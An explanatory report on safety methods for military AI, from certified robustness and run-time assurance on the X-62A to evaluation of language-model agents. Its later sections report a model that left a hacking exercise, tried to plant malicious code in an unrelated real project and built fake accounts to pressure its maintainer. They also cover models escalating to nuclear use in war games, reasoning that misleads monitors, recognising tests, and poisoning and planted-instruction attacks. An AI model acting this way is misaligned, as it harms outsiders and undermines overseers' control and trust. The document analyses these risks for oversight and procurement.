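The formula comes from a geometric argument. Altering the picture by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to the cloud's path. The leading label's value falls from 2.33 by $d/\sigma$, and the runner-up's rises from −2.33 by the same amount. They meet at zero when $d/\sigma$ = 2.33, which makes $d$ about 1.16. With a boundary of any other shape, the leading label loses votes no faster than this.

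The guarantee covers only whether the label stays the same, so if the network labels an ambulance as military, smoothing can certify that mistake as stable. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by running the network on many noisy copies of each picture. Showing with 95 percent confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99 takes at least 299 copies, all given the same label. Checking every picture from a drone that films 30 a second would therefore take nearly 9,000 runs of the network every second.

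A larger problem is that the radius covers so little change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly across them moves each value by 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Suppose instead that a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels, 5 percent of the picture, and changes each value beneath it by 0.5. That change has size 43, about 37 times the certified radius. To certify against it at the same rates of agreement, σ would have to be almost 19. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would make the picture unrecognisable.

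Smoothing is therefore suited to defending against an enemy who has broken into the data feed and wants to avoid alerting the analyst watching it. If nobody is watching, the enemy can replace the whole picture.

A different calculation works better against stickers. The defender classifies many small crops of the picture separately and counts each crop's label as one vote. If a sticker of a given size can touch at most 20 crops, it can move at most 20 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 40 votes is safe. This result depends on an assumed size and number of stickers, both of which the enemy chooses.

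### Adversarial attacks outside the laboratory

Printed patches work against detectors in at least some realistic trials. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a training method for detectors that look for objects from the air, and tests it with patches fixed to the roofs of cars. The patches cut an undefended detector's average confidence that a car was present from 0.83 to 0.01. After ARMOR training, the detector averaged 0.92 on cars without patches and 0.75 on cars with them.

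When the images had motion blur, ARMOR was less confident than the undefended detector on clean cars (0.65 against 0.92), but far more confident on cars with patches (0.59 against 0.11). A force that adopts such training gives up some ability to find ordinary vehicles in exchange for protection against an attack the enemy may not use. The roof patches were also "transfer" patches, which are not tailored to the defence. ARMOR held up against patches on the ground around the cars too, but these also used an existing design, because a ground patch tailored to the defence would have taken over 600 times the resources of a tailored roof patch. That requirement would limit a hostile state less than a research group.

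Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, are more sceptical of the threat. Their study for RAND, a US research organisation, examined attacks meant to hide objects and found many infeasible in operations, because the attacker needs to know too much and has no practical way to deliver the attack. Armies also have proven ways to hide things without attacking an algorithm, such as putting a net over a truck. The threat depends largely on whether an enemy can obtain the detector, or one similar enough to practise on. That is hard when the detector is part of a classified system in a guarded building, and easier when it is on a cheap drone that crashes behind enemy lines.

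In electronic warfare, each side jams the other's radars and radios and adapts to being jammed. RAND takes this history to suggest that no system will stay unbeaten. The advantage goes to the side that notices sooner when a system has been beaten, withdraws it and fields a replacement. For a learned classifier, this means retraining during a war, when there is least time to collect new test evidence.

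DARPA has run two programmes on the problem. It began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists what came out of it:

- Armory, a virtual testbed for comparing defences under repeatable conditions
- a toolbox for attacking and defending models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work in the real world
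- a collection of simple "test dummy" defences for training evaluators

The summary gives no success rates. Turek said in March 2024 that the programme had produced state-of-the-art defences against noise and physical attacks, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing for 2025. GARD demonstrably produced a better way to measure defences, but neither account mentions a fielded weapon that uses the defences themselves.

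The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses risks to AI systems on the battlefield. DARPA's *SABER* says these risks “remain largely unknown” and that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most demonstrations the researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. SABER is to run for 24 months and build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

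The red team may attack anything that feeds the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, complains that earlier work was “overly focused on the model”. His plan, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points of attack, including the surroundings where developers collect training data and the link between a sensor and the software. The team first tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle and then tries to make a drone fail its mission, and it has nine months and four experiments for each. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for SABER (2025), DARPA tells bidders to consider effects on several sensors at once, since the ground vehicle has laser ranging as well as cameras and the drone has a thermal camera. A printed pattern that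 fools a colour camera may not affect the other sensors.

Bastian's plan also gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

$$\frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so $P$ is 0.5. If $T$ and $C$ are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, the score is 2. The goal for the fourth experiment is a 40 percent improvement, to 2.8. The team could reach that by cutting time and cost to 0.29 each while the vehicle still drives at 10 km/h, so anyone assessing the vehicle's vulnerability needs to see $P$ separately.

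Public accounts of SABER so far describe plans and contracts, not results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 to develop attack techniques, and that more awards are possible.

### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Even a well-defended classifier will make mistakes, so it helps if it can indicate which answers are doubtful. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each label. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the labels it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. When a network is overconfident, engineers can divide its raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to percentages. For two labels with raw scores of 4 and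 0, the confidence in the first is 98 percent. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 88 percent without changing the label. Engineers pick the temperature that best fits a set of labelled pictures they kept out of training.

A calibrated classifier can still be useless. In the air-defence example, where 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, a program that gave every track a 0.1 percent chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify any hostile tracks.

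Calibration also fails when the mix of objects changes. Over the rural district, about 66 percent of the reconnaissance drone's alerts were correct, so a calibrated drone would report an average confidence of about 66 percent. Over the more crowded town, only 28 percent were correct, but the drone would still report 66 percent because each vehicle looks the same as before. An enemy can cause this error by parking its trucks in a town.

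The drone also cannot label something new as "neither", because it has only two labels, "military" and "civilian", and its confidences in them must add up to 100 percent. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A common design measures how far the network's internal summary of a picture lies from the summaries of its training pictures, and refers anything beyond a threshold to a person. If engineers set the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar pictures exceed it, the drone will refer about 51 of the district's 1,020 vehicles on an ordinary day. They can measure that rate, but they cannot guarantee how many unfamiliar objects the detector will catch, because they have no representative sample of everything the drone has never filmed.

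An enemy can build decoys that look so much like familiar trucks that the detector is unlikely to refer them to analysts. The enemy can also scatter strange objects along a road until the analysts have more referrals than they can examine.

Detectors of this kind also rely on the network performing well on whatever resembles its training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which developers train a weapon on many climates but validate it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each round of tests. The adjustments gradually fit the weapon to the European test sites, and it may then underperform in the tropics. A detector that compares new pictures with the training set would raise no alarm there, because the training set included the tropics.

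### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least, for example, 95 percent of the time.

Engineers take 999 labelled pictures that the network did not train on. Each picture gets a score, equal to 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label, so a high score marks a picture that the network handled badly. They sort the scores and find the threshold's position from the number of pictures $n$ and the permitted error rate α:

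$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.95 \rceil = 950$$

The threshold is the 950th smallest score. If it is 0.70, the set for a new picture includes every label in which the network is at least 30 percent confident. If the network is 97 percent confident that a vehicle is military, the set contains only "military". If it is split 60 to 40 between two labels, the set contains both, and the drone can refer the picture to an analyst.

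The proof starts by adding the new picture's score to the other 999, which makes 1,000 scores. If the new picture comes from the same source as the rest, and the order in which they arrived doesn't matter, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. The chance that it ranks 950th or lower is therefore 95 percent, and in those cases the set includes the correct label. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. A poor network still meets the target, but it returns both labels more often, which gives the analyst more work.

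The 95 percent figure is an average over possible collections of 999 pictures, and for any one collection the true rate will usually lie between about 93.6 and 96.4 percent. It is also an average over kinds of vehicle, which matters more. If the sets over the district were right for all 1,000 civilian vehicles and wrong for all 20 enemy ones, they would still be right 98 percent of the time and meet the target. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each class. For a 5 percent error rate, they need at least 19 pictures of each class, and preferably hundreds. With fewer than 19, the formula requires a score beyond the largest one they have. Pictures of a new enemy vehicle may be scarce at the start of a war.

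The central step of the proof, that a new score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, fails under distribution shift. In January, snow lowers the network's confidence in correct labels, so the new scores gather near the top. If a quarter of the winter pictures score above 0.70, the sets omit the correct label 25 percent of the time, and nothing in the output reveals it. An enemy can cause even more errors with a paint scheme that reliably keeps the network's confidence in "military" below 30 percent, because the set then omits the correct label for every vehicle painted that way.

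Engineers can partly correct for changed conditions. If they know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration pictures that resemble the new conditions. Another version of the method adjusts the threshold as it runs, widening the sets after each error and narrowing them slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target even as conditions change, but the system has to learn the right answer soon after each prediction, and a drone crew may never find out what a distant vehicle was.

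As of August 2026, these methods were still moving from civilian to military use. Sofia and colleagues propose a first round of adversarial testing by 2027 and an open robustness benchmark by 2029.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance limits what a learned controller can make a machine do, without changing the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a filter between the main controller and the aircraft or vehicle. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule determines when a backup controller takes over. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the rule and the backup, which are much simpler than a neural network. Methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers, so the filter lets engineers use a new controller sooner.

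The switching rule has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 metres and is diving at 100 metres per second. Its backup rolls the wings level and pulls up, losing another 400 metres. The monitor checks every half second, and the aircraft can fall 50 metres between checks, so the rule must hand over at 1,450 metres. A more general monitor repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over immediately. The learned controller may carry on as long as that path stays inside every limit and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain, such as level flight. If the aircraft starts with a safe backup path and the monitor always switches before the last such path is lost, the aircraft stays safe whatever the learned controller commands.

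This reasoning assumes that the sensors are accurate, the calculation matches how the aircraft flies, and the backup works. Designers who doubt any of these widen the margins, so the learned controller gets less use. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write that existing designs are well known to be too conservative and can, in principle, still permit safety violations. In experiments with aircraft models, their algorithm guaranteed safety while letting the experimental controller fly more of the time.

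Simple forms of the idea are well established with human pilots. Collisions with the ground have killed more F-16 pilots than any other cause, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes automatic systems that predict such a collision, roll the aircraft level and pull it up.

### The X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that its Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has "safety trips", first proved in the late 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. An upgrade in 2022 added the computing power for learned models but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, the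 school's chief test pilot, finds a trip "disconcerting" because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse.

AI programs written for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme went from simulated dogfights to flying a real F-16, the X-62A, in under three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The first flight was in December 2022, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights by September 2023. Engineers reprogrammed the software almost daily during the three test periods, as The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code in all. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to head-on passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

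Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights and that the programme recorded no violations of the training rules. On their own, these results prove little about the AI. A system that fails on 13 percent of flights on average could still complete 21 without a failure, and the software changed almost daily. Kohler also gives no count of automatic trips, which would better indicate how often the AI approached a limit.

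The Air Force did not need the AI to have a long record, however. Its case for safety rested mainly on the trips and the safety pilot, and changes to the AI did not affect the evidence for either. Gray told The Air Current that every test was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. One of the hardest problems in testing learned systems is that each update means losing evidence from earlier tests. Run-time assurance offers a way around this problem, at least for the hazards that the monitor covers.

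The arrangement is difficult to copy in an aircraft without a cockpit, because each trip gives control to a person. The Aviationist (2026) notes that when Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A in early 2026, pilots were still on board to disconnect it. An uncrewed fighter would need a backup that could fly home and land by itself. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in 2024 that no civil or military route existed for certifying learned software in flight-critical systems.

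Singletary and colleagues tried a gentler kind of filter on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their filter, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h\}}$$

Here $h$ measures the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the filter responds. λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot flies freely, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. A human pilot tried to push the aircraft through an altitude floor and ceiling, across a boundary on the map, and beyond a limit of 4 g, over five flights and 14 test scenarios. The filter kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and on the right side of the boundary, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g.

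Those overshoots were harmless, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. The overshoots occurred because the filter used a model that treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and simplified the response to commands. The real aircraft behaved slightly differently from the model for which the proof held. Extra margin would prevent the overshoots, but the filter already intervened rather far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the filter. The researchers also intend Guardrails for AI pilots, but these flights tested it only with a human.

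A wrong model can do even more damage. If a monitor had shared the autopilot's miscalculation in the YFQ-42A crash, it could also have misjudged the recovery. An enemy can also attack the measurements. False satellite-navigation signals can shift an aircraft's apparent position, so the monitor keeps it inside the wrong area. A predictable backup is another weakness in combat, because an opponent who knows that an aircraft always levels its wings and pulls up near a certain altitude can force it down to that altitude and wait for the manoeuvre.

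Aiming is harder to protect than steering. A simple monitor can measure altitude, g-force and position, but nobody has an equally simple formula for recognising an ambulance. A monitor can block a weapon outside a mapped area or after a set time, but within those limits the choice of target still depends on the classifier.

Engineers could combine the methods by having the monitor block the weapon unless the conformal set contains only the label "military". That condition is easy to check, and it would stop many doubtful shots. But the set's 5 percent error rate is based on the calibration pictures. If those showed summer farmland, the real error rate might be several times higher after the first snowfall, and the monitor would still enforce the same threshold.

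## What does safety research add for language models and agents?

The monitor on the X-62A works because engineers can write its limits as numbers, such as a minimum altitude. Nobody can write such limits for a language model's answer when an officer asks for three ways to relieve a surrounded garrison. Researchers mostly study language models by putting them in invented situations, counting what they do, and looking for the causes afterwards. This work has uncovered serious faults and produced some useful tools, but it offers no guarantee comparable to a certified radius.

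### Why language models are harder to specify and test

A tester can check a target classifier's label against the vehicle, but there is no correct answer to check a plan against. Experienced officers may disagree about a plan, and nobody learns how a rejected one would have turned out. The trial at Nellis Air Force Base measured whether plans were viable, but a viable plan can still risk a wider war that the commander wants to avoid. A human staff usually knows such limits without being told, but someone has to write them down for a model and will probably leave a few out.

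Answers also vary with wording. *Ask Don't Tell*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that the phrasing of a question affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it agrees with the user. "Confirm that the bridge is undefended" and "Is the bridge defended?" seek the same fact, but the first invites agreement. Testing 200 questions in five wordings, each with three sets of background documents, means running 3,000 combinations. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so each combination needs several runs.

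A language model's mistakes can do more harm when it works as an agent, which means it carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as software, files and the internet. If a chatbot makes a mistake in a draft fuel order, a person can catch it before the order is placed. An agent with access to the ordering system may send the fuel to the wrong depot before anyone checks. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Agents can notice and correct some mistakes, but they can also build on an early one for hours.

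Testing whether a model can do something harmful takes a task and a marking scheme. Finding out whether the model would do it without being asked, given the chance, is much harder. AISI describes tests for this as still at an early stage.

### Simulated crises

The best-known experiments on models' military judgement are in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. They tested five models from three starting points (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran ten games for each combination.

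They sorted the actions into six levels of severity, $x$ = 1 to 6, and scored each action as

$$\text{score} = 2^x - 4$$

A step towards peace scores −2, posturing 4, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear action 60, so 30 steps towards peace cancel one nuclear action. That weighting is a judgement, and the researchers also calculated results under two other scales.

None of the models became significantly less aggressive over the 14 days, and all of them built up their armed forces. In the calm scenario GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 each took none in 30 games, but that result is still compatible with nuclear actions occurring in about one game in ten.

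These models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises another experiment from the same period, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. It reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. Max Lamparth also worked on the eight-nation study, so the two results are not entirely independent.

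Payne's own experiment used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in games against the other two and against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and showed the change only to the side that had made the choice.

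Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Highest level reached, out of 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or above | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions when the rule took effect. Gemini chose its war deliberately. In 21 games, no model used any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

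For testers, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a planning model that passes exercises without a deadline may behave differently when its prompt includes one.

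The games show that a model can recommend or choose nuclear escalation under some conditions, which is enough to refute a supplier who says it never would, but they don't show how often this would happen in a headquarters. The models were playing roles, and Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the "madman" behaviour he found in Gemini may have been the model following instructions. A contest with a winner also gives players little reason to concede. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different prompts could have made their models more or less aggressive. In real use, an officer can also ask a model for options without giving it the power to launch anything.

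However, military users will also give models roles, goals and deadlines. A ministry could run a more relevant experiment by giving the same written crisis to a model and to several human staffs, asking each for options, and comparing how many of the options escalate. It would need to repeat this whenever the model changed. All three of Payne's models already have successors, and it is unclear from his results whether the successors escalate less.

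### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026 a test gave evidence of how a model behaves outside a game. AISI was measuring hacking ability with exercises in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

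In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The institute's security team noticed something was wrong when it detected unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Nobody had asked for any of this, and the project's maintainer was not part of the exercise's target. AISI treats the episode as a failure of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits it has been given. It was also a failure of containment, since the model could not have reached anyone without an internet connection.

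In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find the cause by replaying the run with simulated tools. During a long task, software periodically replaces an agent's working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

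After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run when it was left to continue the task. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition usually worked, but a commander would be unlikely to accept a subordinate ignoring an order about one time in eight. Instructions to a model are usually more prominent than a section of a summary, so the failure rate in real use may be lower.

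This gap between what models say and what they do matters to anyone who evaluates a model by questioning it. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. A ministry could get good answers from a model to a thousand questions about the laws of war and still know little about how it behaves hours into a task.

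Mythos 5 also reasoned poorly in the replays. It often concluded from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the project's maintainer was simulated, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every example they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task too heavily, but concede that their evidence for that cause is indirect because they lack details of the training.

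To see whether the incident was a fluke, the team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 and 7 percent, and the other four models in 1 percent or fewer. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it might rise if someone removed the practical obstacle that the model usually gave as its reason for stopping. Opus 5, by contrast, usually stopped because the attack was harmful or out of scope.

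These results all come from hacking exercises with safeguards off, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that they apply to other work. We can't infer from them that a model drafting supply plans would behave this way in 60 percent of cases. But a military cyber unit might well want the same safeguards off, and its agents would have to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones on a network that contains both.

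### Why a recognised test is weaker evidence

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the 100 exercises, but they also identified the exercises as tests of alignment far more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. The investigators could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

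Test results are less informative when a model can recognise that it is being tested. If a model completes 300 independent runs without misbehaving, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 1 percent of similar situations. But if it recognises the test in 240 of those runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 60 are informative about ordinary use, and they rule out only rates above 5 percent. If it recognises every test, the 300 runs provide no evidence of how it acts when it believes the stakes are real. Testers may not know which of these cases applies, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

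Bad conduct in a recognised test is different, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing it as harmless play, because models also judge situations to be fake when they are real. In the test where GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs. But Mythos 5 referred to the real people in the July incident as "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

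Armed forces would face this problem more than most users because they rehearse so much. A headquarters might use a planning agent in twenty exercises before using it in a war, with similar maps, message formats and unit names each time. The agent could treat an exercise as real, or treat the war as another exercise and be careless with real lives.

More realistic tests help, but realism is hard to achieve. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent confined on its research platform identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was.

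### Evaluation before release

Developers run many of these tests themselves before releasing a model, and some publish arguments based on the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of an assurance case. It claims, for example, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

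In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed with the section's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. However, they judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They accepted the conclusion mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This reassurance is temporary, since every new release is more capable.

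In its review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, a defence ministry would not normally let a missile manufacturer decide whether a test report is published.

### Training a model to follow intended values

Rivera and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the later training on what counts as a good answer. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, compared with none for the finished GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because this version also follows instructions badly and received a shorter history of the game. But the difference is large, and it is some of the clearest evidence that such training changes a model's behaviour in a military setting.

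Mythos 5's good answers and bad conduct suggest that its training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, developers need to train and grade models on whole tasks, including those where the correct result is to stop and report failure. For example, a force would want a logistics agent to do this if it could find no legal way to move the ammunition on time.

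Further training can also undo earlier training. Rivera and colleagues cite research in which it was fairly easy to return a model to something like its original state. A ministry that adapts a model to its own doctrine and vocabulary may unintentionally weaken the supplier's safety training, so it needs to repeat the supplier's evaluations on the adapted version. Safety training may also serve the developer's intentions rather than the ministry's, for example by making a model refuse tasks that the ministry considers lawful and necessary. The dispute over contract terms for Claude concerned a similar disagreement.

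### Poisoned data and planted instructions

An enemy can interfere with a language model through data poisoning, which means planting text in the material that developers will use to train it. The planted text might train the model to give bad advice only when a certain phrase appears, so ordinary tests do not reveal the fault. If the trigger is five words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{20}$ possible phrases. Testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years.

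Work by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in 2025 that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. Developers can screen their sources and record where each document came from, but much of their training data comes from the open internet, where anyone can publish. A ministry has more control over the data it adds itself. It can restrict who can change that data and keep earlier versions, so that it can retrain the model if it finds a problem.

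Planted instructions work on a model that has already been trained. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is examining as one stream of text, and it can mistake part of a document for an instruction. Suppose an agent is summarising captured papers, and one contains a line telling any AI assistant to report that the 4th Battalion has withdrawn. A human analyst would find that line odd and probably revealing, but the agent may comply. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried this technique on other AI coding assistants.

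Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add filters to catch them. Both methods depend on software recognising the instructions, which an attacker can keep rewording. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for prompts that defeat the strongest defences against misuse, which suggests that persistent attackers will keep getting past filters of this general kind.

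A safer approach is to limit what a deceived agent can do. For example, an agent that reads captured papers might have no way to send orders or change the operational map, so its summary has to pass through a person or a separate program. This resembles run-time assurance, because the limit holds whatever the model produces. However, each barrier slows the agent down, and commanders want agents because they can read a report and act on it at once. The limits also do not prevent a false summary from misleading the person who reads it.

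### Looking inside the model and watching what it does

Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity to find out what it is computing. If it worked fully, an inspector could check whether a model had recognised a test or had a hidden trigger, without relying on the model's own account. In the Mythos 5 investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on such accounts in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either.

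Most monitoring relies on text. Today's models typically write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, often another model, reads both the reasoning and the actions. The reasoning can reveal much that a customer would miss by reading only the model's final account. In AISI's sabotage tests, researchers gave models a history in which sabotage was already under way. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning contradicted what it told the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models.

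But a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty argument that its targets were simulated would have made its actions look acceptable. A monitor needs to check claims like this against other evidence, such as a list of real addresses, instead of judging whether the argument sounds right.

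Scale also makes monitoring difficult. After its first incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth. A second search covered roughly 481 million. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. No human staff could have read them all, so the result depends on how well one Claude model detects misconduct by another. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. That delay may be tolerable in research, but an agent that helps run an air campaign needs a monitor that can stop an action before it takes effect. Every false alarm from such a monitor holds up a legitimate order.

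### What a defence ministry would have to ask for

A ministry that buys a language model cannot see most of this evidence unless the contract provides for it. At a minimum it would need:

- Test results for the exact version and set-up it will use. Mythos 5's conduct in July came from a version with its hacking safeguards off, and results from the ordinary product would have said little about it. The supplier should also give notice before changing the model, with enough time to repeat the tests.
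- The number of runs and failures for each test, with an estimate of how often the model recognised that it was in one.
- Full records of the failures, including the model's reasoning. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version of its report.
- Reviewers whom the supplier cannot veto.
- Access for its own testers, who can write scenarios from classified plans and vary the deadlines, the wording and the apparent reality of the situation.
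- Monitoring that works on a classified network. A supplier that may not read the transcripts cannot watch the model there, so the ministry needs the tools, the reasoning text and people trained to use them.
- An account of where the training data came from and how the supplier checked it for poisoning.
- Prompt reports of incidents elsewhere that involve the same model. AISI published its first account within a week of detecting the July incident.

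Suppliers have reasons to resist, because full reasoning text can help a competitor copy a model and details of training are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A ministry could instead choose a model whose internal numbers are public and run it on its own computers. It could then inspect the model and prevent unannounced changes, but it would have to do the monitoring and much of the safety testing itself.

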